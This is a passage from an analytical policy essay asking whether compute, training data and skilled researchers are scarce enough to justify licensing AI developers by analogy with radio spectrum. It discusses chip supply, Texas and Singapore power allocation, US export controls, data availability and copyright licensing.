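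The missing material is secret rather than scarce. Moonshot's notes on how it cleaned its data would be as useful to the hundredth reader as to the first. A government could require developers to publish such notes. Copyright or trade-secret law might prevent this, but no physical limit would. Whether the data itself is running out and whether there are enough chips to train on it are separate questions.

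## Whether computing power is scarce enough

Computing power is much more plausibly scarce than models are. Any number of people can use the same model weights at once, but a chip that is training one laboratory's model cannot train another's at the same time. In 2026 buyers were waiting for chips, for the memory inside them and, longest of all, for electricity. It is less clear that this shortage resembles the one in radio, where a new user can disrupt existing users' signals.

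### Where supply runs short

An accelerator such as Nvidia's H200 combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A separate plant mounts the two parts side by side on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Very few companies can do any of these steps. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the processors and does most of the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory. A shortage of capacity at any one step limits the supply of finished accelerators, even if the other steps have capacity to spare.

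TSMC said in late 2024 that it was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year, would probably double it again in 2025, and still could not meet demand. Micron announced in December 2025 that it had sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026.

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take longer than making the chips for it. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, reported that companies were asking to connect projects needing more than 474 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, with data centres accounting for about 90 per cent of this. The grid's record demand, set in July, was 91 gigawatts. According to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), ERCOT, the grid's operator, expected to publish a transmission plan for the first group of large projects in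 autumn 2027. The developers of most projects hoped to have them running by 2030. A company can build its own power station, but at the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the main makers of large gas turbines, had orders stretching into 2029.

The Texas figure greatly overstates the shortage, because requesting a connection costs little compared with building a data centre. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* reports that most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 2026 to enter ERCOT's study. A 75-megawatt project would have to put up $3.75 million, but would cost hundreds of millions to build. Cheap applications also swelled the queue for cellular licences in the 1980s, when 400,000 were filed. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts, according to National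 Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Even the top tier equals almost three-quarters of the record demand.

The shortage of chips is also open to dispute. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, implied that its chips had sold out. The company later explained that cloud firms could rent out every H100 and H200 they had, but that this did not mean it was unable to fill new orders. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, his comment had by then fuelled worries about supply. People who call compute scarce often mistake evidence that rental chips are fully booked for proof that manufacturers cannot keep up with orders, or the reverse.

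A few cloud companies own much of the stock, as Wheeler has complained, so most developers rent. Amazon cut the rental prices of many of its AI machines by up to 45 per cent in June 2025. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving a machine with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, or just under $5 per chip. Smaller firms charged closer to $2 or $3 an hour for similar chips in 2025.

### What one large training run costs

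Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, about one and a half times Epoch AI's tentative estimate for GPT-5. An H200 chip can in theory do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and other chips, so a realistic figure is 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴).

1. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip.
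2. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so this is about 69 million chip-hours.
3. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so the laboratory needs about 32,000 chips to finish in three months.
4. At $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $139 million. At Amazon's price of January 2026 it costs about $345 million.

A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 4,000 servers need about 41 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do a little more than twice as much arithmetic per second, so about 14,000 of them might be enough, though each costs more to rent.

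The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and experiments that did not directly produce a released model. A newcomer that could afford $345 million for one run would still be far behind.

At these prices, a large company or a rich government could afford a 10²⁶ training run, but a university department could not. In *Red Lion*, White distinguished this ordinary lack of equipment from a shortage of frequencies, so it is not enough on its own to meet the test.

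### Buyers compete without interfering

Computing power is rival. It is also excludable, since data centres can be locked and cloud companies can close accounts. It can be measured in chip-hours, which anyone can count and price.

Computing power does much worse on the test of whether users harm one another in ways that prices and contracts do not settle. If a laboratory rents 32,000 chips, other customers may have to pay more or wait, but the chips they are already using work as well as before. The higher price is a pecuniary externality, like a rise in house prices. Two radio stations on the same frequency both lose their listeners, but when two laboratories want the same cluster, one still gets to use it while the other looks elsewhere.

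When orders exceed supply, Nvidia decides whose to fill first, so price alone doesn't determine who gets chips. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, told investors in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had spent a dinner begging Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for GPUs. A small firm without that kind of access has a legitimate complaint about how one seller treats its customers, but a law requiring developers to hold a licence would not give the firm's orders higher priority.

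Supply also grows very quickly. Epoch estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had doubled about every ten months since 2019. At that rate it grows 64-fold in five years, whereas the FM band has had the same 100 channels since the 1940s.

Demand has grown as well. Epoch has estimated that compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, faster than the stock of Nvidia chips has grown. A developer trying to match the most advanced models could therefore face a worse shortage each year even as factories produce more chips. This is a serious problem for developers who are behind, but it arises because their rivals keep raising the standard. The compute needed to reach any fixed standard falls over time, as Kimi K2.5 showed.

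### Slow construction and the comparison with spectrum

A defender of the scarcity argument can answer that growth over five years does little to relieve scarcity now. A chip factory takes about three years to build and a power connection may take as long, while open models catch up with closed ones in months. For anyone planning a model today, the supply of computing power in 2028 is nearly as fixed as the FM band.

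These delays make the shortage last longer than a shortage of pianos would, but it still counts as temporary under the fourth question of the test, because a lasting rise in price leads companies to build more chip plants and power stations. Even a fixed supply would not be enough to justify licensing, since prices can ration it, as they do with land in Manhattan. Radio was different because of interference, so the delays matter to the comparison only if they leave users able to damage one another.

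Large electricity customers can disrupt the supply to others on the same grid. Generators have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use at every moment. If a large new customer takes more than the lines can carry, the operator may have to cut off people who were connected long before. A sudden drop in demand can be as bad. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far.

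A household that loses power because of a data centre never agreed to the risk and cannot easily bargain over it. This is the closest parallel between compute and spectrum, and it is a good reason to make large customers get permission before they connect to the grid. But the reason applies to any large user of grid electricity, including an aluminium smelter, and it does not apply to a data centre with its own generators and no grid connection.

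Engineering and prices can reduce the problem, as they do in radio. The Texas connection process has a route for customers who let ERCOT cut their power when local lines are overloaded, which works like a Wi-Fi device waiting for a clear channel. Texas officials have also proposed a standard contract under which a large customer would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects it. Both measures let more users share the grid with less harm to other users, though neither adds a power station.

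### Chips for China

The United States requires a licence to export advanced chips to China. Since 15 January 2026, its licensing policy for some of these chips has taken American supply into account. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for those exports with case-by-case review.

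The new policy covers chips up to roughly the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. A chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000, and its memory must transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip does each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840.

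An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips beyond normal waiting times, and that factories will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number American users have received since it went on sale. If Americans have received a million H200s, at most 500,000 may go to China and Macau. The ceiling for each chip will almost stop rising as American customers move to newer ones.

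Other conditions have nothing to do with supply. The buyer must not be a military user and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and must do so in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25 per cent duty that President Trump imposed on such imports at the same time.

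Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved 879,868, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. At the rate assumed above, that many H200s could carry out 27 three-month training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. But in July the responsible official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

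Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where the government was restricting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors. These chips had already been made and Chinese companies wanted them, so a government rule, rather than a shortage, was limiting the supply.

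The approvals are also some evidence about the American market. An exporter using the new policy had to show, or promise to show before shipping, that American customers would not have to wait longer. If the certificates were accurate, chips of this class were not especially scarce in the United States in early 2026. But exporters gain by finding no shortage, as the Italian beach businesses did. Chris McGuire, a former national security official, doubts that the department seriously examined the security risks of these sales, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. There is little reason to think it examined supply more carefully.

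The supply conditions protect American buyers once somebody has decided to sell to China, but the bureau justifies the licence requirement itself on national security grounds. It would presumably still want a licence if factories could make as many chips as anyone ordered.

### First refusal for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act, proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2 September 2025), would have given American supply more weight in export licensing. Before exporting advanced chips to a "country of concern", such as China, a company would have had to certify that it had given American buyers first refusal.

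Under the version that the Senate passed in October 2025, an exporter would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the sale to create one, according to Mondaq. Transformer adds that the exporter could not have offered foreign buyers better prices. Under the House version, published on the U.S. Congress website, an application without the certificate would have failed.

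Supporters based their argument on scarcity. In Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that because supply is limited, every advanced chip sold abroad is one that Americans cannot use. This is true in any month when the factories are full, but it is less convincing over several years, because foreign orders also help pay for new factories. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warns that the certificates could damage the global market for American chips.

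The backlog condition would have made the Act stricter than a right of first refusal alone. Suppose American customers have ordered 100,000 newer chips and will wait six months for them, while 10,000 older chips that none of them wants sit in a warehouse. If the condition covers backlogs of any advanced chip, and not just the chip for sale, the exporter cannot sell the older ones to China, even though doing so would delay nobody. The condition's effect therefore depends on how officials define what is scarce, which is the first question of the test.

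Congress dropped the provision from the final defence law for fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the provision had supporters in both parties and Nvidia opposed it. The January rule then brought back a milder version of part of the idea. It includes a test of whether a sale would delay American orders, but does not require companies to offer Americans the chips first.

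Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put a different measure, the AI Overwatch Act, into the next defence bill. The act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The case for such a ban does not depend on any shortage of chips for American buyers.

### Singapore's competition for megawatts

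Singapore rations the power capacity of data centres directly. It has little land and few sources of clean energy, and for several years it allowed no new data centres. Caillavet (2025) reports in *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* that the government lifted this moratorium and awarded 80 megawatts in 2023.

A second competition opened in December 2025, offering at least 200 megawatts and possibly more for projects that used new kinds of green energy (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Launch of Second Data Centre*, 2025). The minimum standards required each centre to get at least half its power from green sources and to keep its total electricity use to no more than 1.25 times that of its computing equipment (Withers, *Singapore's second data centre call for application*). Under that limit, the 41-megawatt training run would draw at most about 51 megawatts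 in all.

Singapore's government received more than 20 data centre proposals. In August 2026 it provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). All four must build on Jurong Island. Officials will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another round.

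This is a limited-number licence in the full sense, and it meets much of the test. The scarce resource is measured in megawatts, and the permit covers that capacity. The limit is partly natural and partly set by policy, since the government was willing to offer more capacity to greener projects.

The method of choosing among the proposals is easier to criticise. Officials compared them partly on how they would contribute to Singapore's economy, including through research with local partners. A shortage of power explains why officials had to reject some proposals and consider efficiency, but not why they should consider research partnerships. The FCC's comparative hearings had the same weakness. An auction among operators that met the energy standards would also have allocated 200 megawatts, and the public would have received the value of the permits in cash.

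The four winners rent out space, power and cooling for other companies' computers, and none of them mainly develops AI models. A customer could use an awarded site to train a frontier model or to store photographs, as long as the building met its conditions.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the main Texas grid, and said that none could move forward until the audit was complete. His stated priority was the "safety and quality of life" of Texans (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The audit covers water, tax incentives, ownership and effects on neighbours as well as electricity.

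ERCOT had to halt Batch Zero, a process it had been about to begin, which studies large projects together and divides the available grid capacity among them. It also stopped letting new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on. A separate survey of local effects applies at 25 megawatts and above, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

The pause's exceptions include centres that are already approved and under construction, centres that supply all their own power, and centres in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, according to KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Exempting self-powered centres makes sense if the pause is meant to protect the grid, but less sense if it is meant to protect the water supply.

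A 100-megawatt steel mill strains the grid as a data centre does, but the pause on switching projects on applied only to computing. It therefore fits the shortage less well than Batch Zero, which covers large users of every kind. The pause would also have been a poor way to control advanced AI, if that had been the aim, because a centre of about 50 megawatts could hold the chips for the 10²⁶ run and would have fallen below the 75-megawatt limit.

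In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. That halt ended in mid-November, and some reports wrongly said the whole freeze was over. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals, and ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December. Abbott had meanwhile lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa. She campaigned on keeping approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. A measure introduced as an audit of a few months could therefore last much longer, for reasons well beyond a lack of power lines.

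### Free time on public machines

Governments also own computers and decide which researchers may use them. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and its partners began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers apply by describing their project, and those accepted get time on public supercomputers or on machines that companies contribute. Britain has a similar scheme. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia accelerators.

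Time on a public agency's computers is free, and time given to one researcher is unavailable to others. More people want it than can have it, so the agency has to ration access to its own machines. This differs from licensing because a researcher whose application fails may still lawfully do the same work on any other computer, if they can pay for it.

The amounts are small compared with what training a frontier model takes. Isambard-AI's chips are roughly as fast as an H200, so the 10²⁶ run would occupy the whole machine for about 17 months. Public allocations can help academics study models and train modest ones, but they can do little to relieve a shortage among companies competing to build the largest. Licensing those companies would not free any time on Isambard-AI.

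### Rented chips and the weights they produce

A laboratory can also use a chip without importing it. Chinese companies have trained models on American chips in other countries' data centres, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that an operator abroad may now need a licence to start supplying significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even from chips already on site. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips.

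One condition of the January rule applies to models as well as chips. If a Chinese buyer of H200s rents them out, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on those chips to users not named in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this could prevent a customer from publishing an open-weight model.

Even so, the condition depends on which chips a developer used to train the model. A developer that trained an identical model on Chinese processors would not need the bureau's permission to publish it, and the condition has no threshold for what a model can do. Its purpose is to stop people from getting round a control on hardware by passing on what the hardware made. A shortage of chips would not explain it, since sending a file to one more user leaves nobody with fewer chips. None of this affects K3's weights,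 which are already public.

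## Whether training data is scarce enough

Text is non-rival, like model weights and unlike chips, because any number of developers can train on the same document without using it up. It is also excludable, because a firm that owns data can keep it from others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, presents a model in which society gains when many firms use the same data, but a firm may hoard the data it owns for fear that a rival will use it to overtake the firm.

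Some owners share their data freely. In November 2026, a university in Abu Dhabi released six models and 21.6 terabytes of training data for anyone to download (*K2-Horizon*, 2026).

Collecting text can be rival even though the text itself is not. Developers gather web pages with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically and take up a website's server capacity. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. This load is a reason to limit how fast crawlers fetch pages, whatever their owners do with the text.

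People who call data scarce may mean that the world is running out of human writing, that owners are restricting access to existing data, or that the most useful data was never public.

### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training runs to reach the size of the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Their longer paper of the same name, which Villalobos and colleagues first posted in 2022 and later revised, gives the method:

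1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion.
3. Much of this text is poor, and developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of it without making the model worse.
4. A model can learn from the same text more than once, which makes the usable part worth three to five times its size.

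Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting it three times, for example, gives 306 trillion.

The demand forecast combined past growth in datasets with a rule about compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a developer gets the most capable model for its compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of *C* FLOP needs √(20*C*/6) tokens. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP that would occupy 32,000 chips for three months needs about 18 trillion tokens. A run 500 times larger needs only about 22 times as much text, or some 400 trillion tokens, roughly the stock projected for 2028. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use more text than the rule suggests, and could reach the limit a year or more earlier.

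The 2022 version of the forecast wrongly predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The estimate of the stock rose after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than curated collections, and that repeating text does little harm. The amount of usable text therefore depends partly on technique, much as the number of radio stations a city can hold depends on the quality of its receivers.

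The newer forecast is harder to judge. It started from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and past growth of 2.4 times a year, which would give about 58 trillion in 2026. Epoch AI has since put the growth rate at 3.7 times a year. But it lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion and 33 trillion for its two models. On these figures, the largest datasets hardly grew in a year. Epoch also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that number is doubtful because it is more than six times the figure for a smaller model released the same day. The leading closed developers do not publish the sizes of their datasets. If datasets grew by 2.4 times a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, but that growth may have stopped.

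"Used up" is also misleading, because the stock sets the same limit for every developer, however many train on it. If a licensing authority turned away nine developers out of ten, the tenth would have no more text to train on. The limit is fairly natural, since 10 million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages, according to the paper. But the stock still fails the test because it is non-rival.

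### Getting more out of the same text

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used about 400 training runs to measure the value of repeating data. One model trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times, and a second model of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens without repetition. The first model's prediction error was only 0.5 per cent higher.

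Repeating training text helps less with each pass. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fits a formula to its results, in which text seen once and then repeated *R* times is worth about 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4)) times its size in new text. By this formula, four passes (*R* = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times.

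Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) how a developer should train a model on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. Repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made results worse, because the model memorised the text. They improved results by penalising large parameters 30 times more strongly than usual, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited computing power, the combined method could match their baseline using about a fifth as much text. They also trained a single model, an eighth the size of the group, to imitate the group's predictions, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit of averaging.

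These experiments used 200 million tokens, about 165,000 times fewer than DeepSeek's larger model used, so the saving at full scale is an extrapolation. The method also uses more computing to make up for having less text, which moves the shortage from data to chips.

Developers can also have models write training text. Villalobos and colleagues thought in 2024 that this reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. They cited experiments in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models became less varied and less realistic, though mixing in human-written text reduced the damage.

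By late 2026, training on synthetic data had spread well beyond small trials. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train the *K2-Horizon* models are synthetic, and four of the six models trained on a shared collection of 22 trillion tokens. The team used two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to write solutions to about 250 million mathematical problems, and did not check most of the solutions. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps. In the team's own tests, its largest model came first or second among five open-weight models on most coding and agent tasks, but was weaker on expert-level science.

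The team did not train a matching model on 22 trillion tokens of human text, so its results do not show that synthetic text is as good. It also found signs that human text still matters. Small models improved quickly on mathematics and worked examples but then stopped improving, whereas ordinary web text became more useful as models grew. The team predicted that the data mix that worked best for a model with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three for a model with 32 billion. Much of the synthetic text also drew on web documents, and the models that generated it were trained on human writing.

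In a training environment, a model learns by attempting tasks in a simulated setting, such as fixing a bug on a computer, rather than by copying text. A program scores the results. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that training a model this way, with no worked examples from people, raised the share of problems it solved in a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The K2-Horizon team used the method for search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions. It works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can reliably judge qualities such as the wisdom of an essay.

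### Sites that turn crawlers away

A website can ask crawlers to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt, and can forbid them in its terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced both from 2016 to April 2024 for 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections. In one year, the share of text from sites whose robots.txt excluded an AI crawler from every page rose from about 1 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent. Terms of service restricted about half of all the text.

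The figures for robots.txt overstate what any one developer lost, because Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it shut out at least one of several organisations. Of the text from the largest sites in one collection, 26 per cent was restricted for OpenAI but only 4 per cent for Meta, probably because site owners had not thought to list Meta's crawler. A robots.txt file is also a request with no legal force of its own, and news reports have accused several AI companies of ignoring it.

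More websites have since tried to keep AI crawlers out. Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that 60 per cent of reputable news sites asked at least one AI crawler not to collect their pages by May 2025, up from 23 per cent in September 2023. Only 9 per cent of misinformation sites did so, so a developer that respects these requests will collect relatively more misinformation. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page.

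Blocking crawlers does not remove copies made earlier. One of the collections that Longpre and colleagues studied dates from April 2019, and people can still download it. The restrictions therefore most affect new writing and developers who did not copy the web earlier. They also affect people who do not build commercial models. Researchers in many fields use Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, which many sites block to stop AI companies from getting their pages through it.

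Courts disagree on whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, the American exception for some unauthorised copying. He also ruled that the company could not keep a library of pirated books, and it later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors' evidence was weak. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised.

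Under the fourth question of the test, this shortage results from rules and owners' choices. The text already exists, and a different ruling or changes to robots.txt files could make trillions of tokens available overnight, whereas no ruling could add FM channels in New York that way.

### Data that was never public

Developers increasingly want data that they can't collect by crawling the web, so they pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write example answers or grade a model's attempts. Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, said in 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. An hour of an expert's time can go to only one developer. Many developers could train on the finished answers, but the one that paid for them usually keeps them secret. Higher pay draws more experts into the work, so this is ordinary economic scarcity.

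Private records are far more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, or 1,000 trillion. They doubt that developers will use much of this text, because doing so would gravely violate people's privacy, much of it is poor, and competing companies hold it. Using all of it would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. Most people want to keep the privacy protection that puts these messages out of reach. An authority that wanted to control their use would regulate the records themselves, whether a developer or an advertiser wanted them.

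A company with many users also learns from their corrections and complaints, which a newcomer cannot buy. A government can order the company to share that kind of data. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its data on how people use its search engine. He did so under competition law, without requiring anyone to hold a licence to run a search engine.

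### Whether private deals entrench large firms

Many website owners block crawlers so they can sell access. News reports put Google's deal with the forum site Reddit at about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's with the publisher News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. DeepSeek says it trains on licensed third-party data as well as public web pages.

The economist Christian Peukert argued in ProMarket in 2025 that such deals favour firms that are already large. The lawyers and specialists needed to negotiate and audit a contract cost a small developer about as much as a big one. A contract may also be exclusive, or give one buyer earlier access or a discount. A developer with better data then attracts more users, who supply more data. Among sellers, large publishers can bargain, while a freelance journalist or a small forum can't.

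He adds that old data loses its value. In an experiment he and colleagues ran on a news site, personalised recommendations stopped attracting extra clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what each reader had clicked. The result is a poor guide to language models, since a grammar book or a proof does not become outdated in a day, but it does apply to questions about current events.

There is little evidence that data deals already decide who can compete. Reddit sold access to both Google and OpenAI, so that contract was not exclusive. Its reported price is also less than half the $139 million that the example large training run would cost at the lowest rental rate. But a developer that needed twenty such contracts would pay much more. The K2-Horizon team built competitive open models on web crawls, public collections and synthetic text, which suggests that a newcomer can still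 get quite far without deals with the big publishers. Peukert's warning is more convincing about the future, as a growing share of good new writing goes behind paywalls.

### Compulsory and collective copyright licences

A public licence to develop models would not open any of this text, because its holder would still face robots.txt restrictions and legal challenges from publishers. Peukert instead proposes a statutory copyright licence that would let developers train on all copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. A tribunal would set and review the fee, and collecting societies, which already gather royalties for musicians and writers, would distribute the money to large and small copyright owners. Peukert belongs to two of these societies, VG WORT and GEMA.

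Congress did something similar in 1909 for piano rolls, the perforated paper that player pianos played from. The Aeolian Company had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers, and lawmakers feared a monopoly. They gave composers a right over rolls of their music, but once a composer had let one manufacturer use a song, the others could use it for two cents a roll, and nobody needed a licence to make the player pianos themselves.

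In December 2025 a committee convened by India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect royalties linked to the developers' revenue. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers mine such works without paying.

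Rights holders object mainly to losing the power to refuse. A novelist may not want any machine to imitate her, whatever the fee, and a newspaper may want to sell to one developer but not another. Large publishers could also lose money. If developers paid $5 billion a year and the societies divided it equally among 250 billion web pages, each page would earn 2 cents. News Corp would need 2.5 billion pages to match the roughly $50 million a year that OpenAI reportedly pays it. Peukert would vary fees with the value of the data, but measuring what one article adds to a model trained on trillions of tokens is very hard.

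Collective licensing avoids some of this because owners choose whether to join. Peukert mentions schemes in the United States, Australia and Germany. The US Copyright Office said in May 2025 that the government should let voluntary markets develop before intervening. But a voluntary scheme covers only its members, so a developer could still have to deal with thousands of owners outside it.

Developers object that they would be paying for something that may already be legal. If Alsup is right, anyone who buys a book can train on it without a further fee. Countries such as Japan allow most training without permission, so a high fee elsewhere could move the work abroad. A fee of $1 per million tokens would come to $20 million for a collection of 20 trillion tokens, which OpenAI could easily afford but a university might not. A fee based on revenue would spare the university, but it would collect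 little from a company that gives its weights away while other firms earn money by running them.

Some open developers want an exemption. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that openness does not excuse copyright infringement or breach of contract, and that releasing an unlawfully trained model passes the problem on to everyone who uses it. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, would protect only non-profit organisations whose main purpose is scientific research. These organisations would have to forbid commercial use of what they release, require others to share their changes on the same terms, and give access only to verified researchers from non-profit institutions.

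These conditions would exclude nearly every open-weight model that matters to Wheeler's argument. Moonshot is a company, and anyone can download Kimi K3. K2-Horizon comes from a university, but its copyright licence allows commercial use and nobody checks who downloads it. If courts decided that training needs permission and legislators adopted only Atkinson's exemption, developers would have to pay for the text they train on or stop publishing models that anyone may use.

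## Whether skilled people are scarce enough

A developer with plenty of chips and text still needs people who know how to turn them into a model. Their time is rival, because a researcher who spends a week on one laboratory's training run cannot spend it on another's. But once a researcher publishes a method, anyone can use it, so the knowledge is non-rival.

### How many people can do the work

Nobody has a good count of the people able to build a frontier model. Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, puts the number at "perhaps only a few hundred" but gives no method. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports an interview in which Altman said companies were paying enormous sums to "a very small number of people", but guessed that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people worldwide could do such work. Both may be true if companies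 bid only for people who have already done it. Altman was also losing staff to a rival, which gave him a reason to call them replaceable.

Estimates of the number of AI workers based on employment records depend on how an AI worker is defined. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) searched US job records from 2010 to 2023 and counted everyone whose job title or description contained a word from a list of AI skills. It found about 1.2 million people, many of whom probably applied AI rather than built models.

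In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard. They looked for people who could build and train a model like GPT-2 (a small OpenAI model from 2019) from scratch and work out why a training run had gone wrong. Two reviewers judged 585 CVs, and the team used their judgements to calibrate keyword searches and three language models. They then applied these methods to 403 consulting firms with about 3.27 million employees, and estimated that 1,121 of those employees met the standard, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165.

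That estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on an assumption about how many staff are experts. The method classes about 7 in every 100 people who lack the skill as having it, so without a correction it would wrongly count some 240,000 of the firms' employees. To correct for this, the team assumed in advance what share of staff were experts (0.1 per cent on average at the largest firms). The same method found only 9 researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, a figure that Schons and colleagues themselves call implausibly low.

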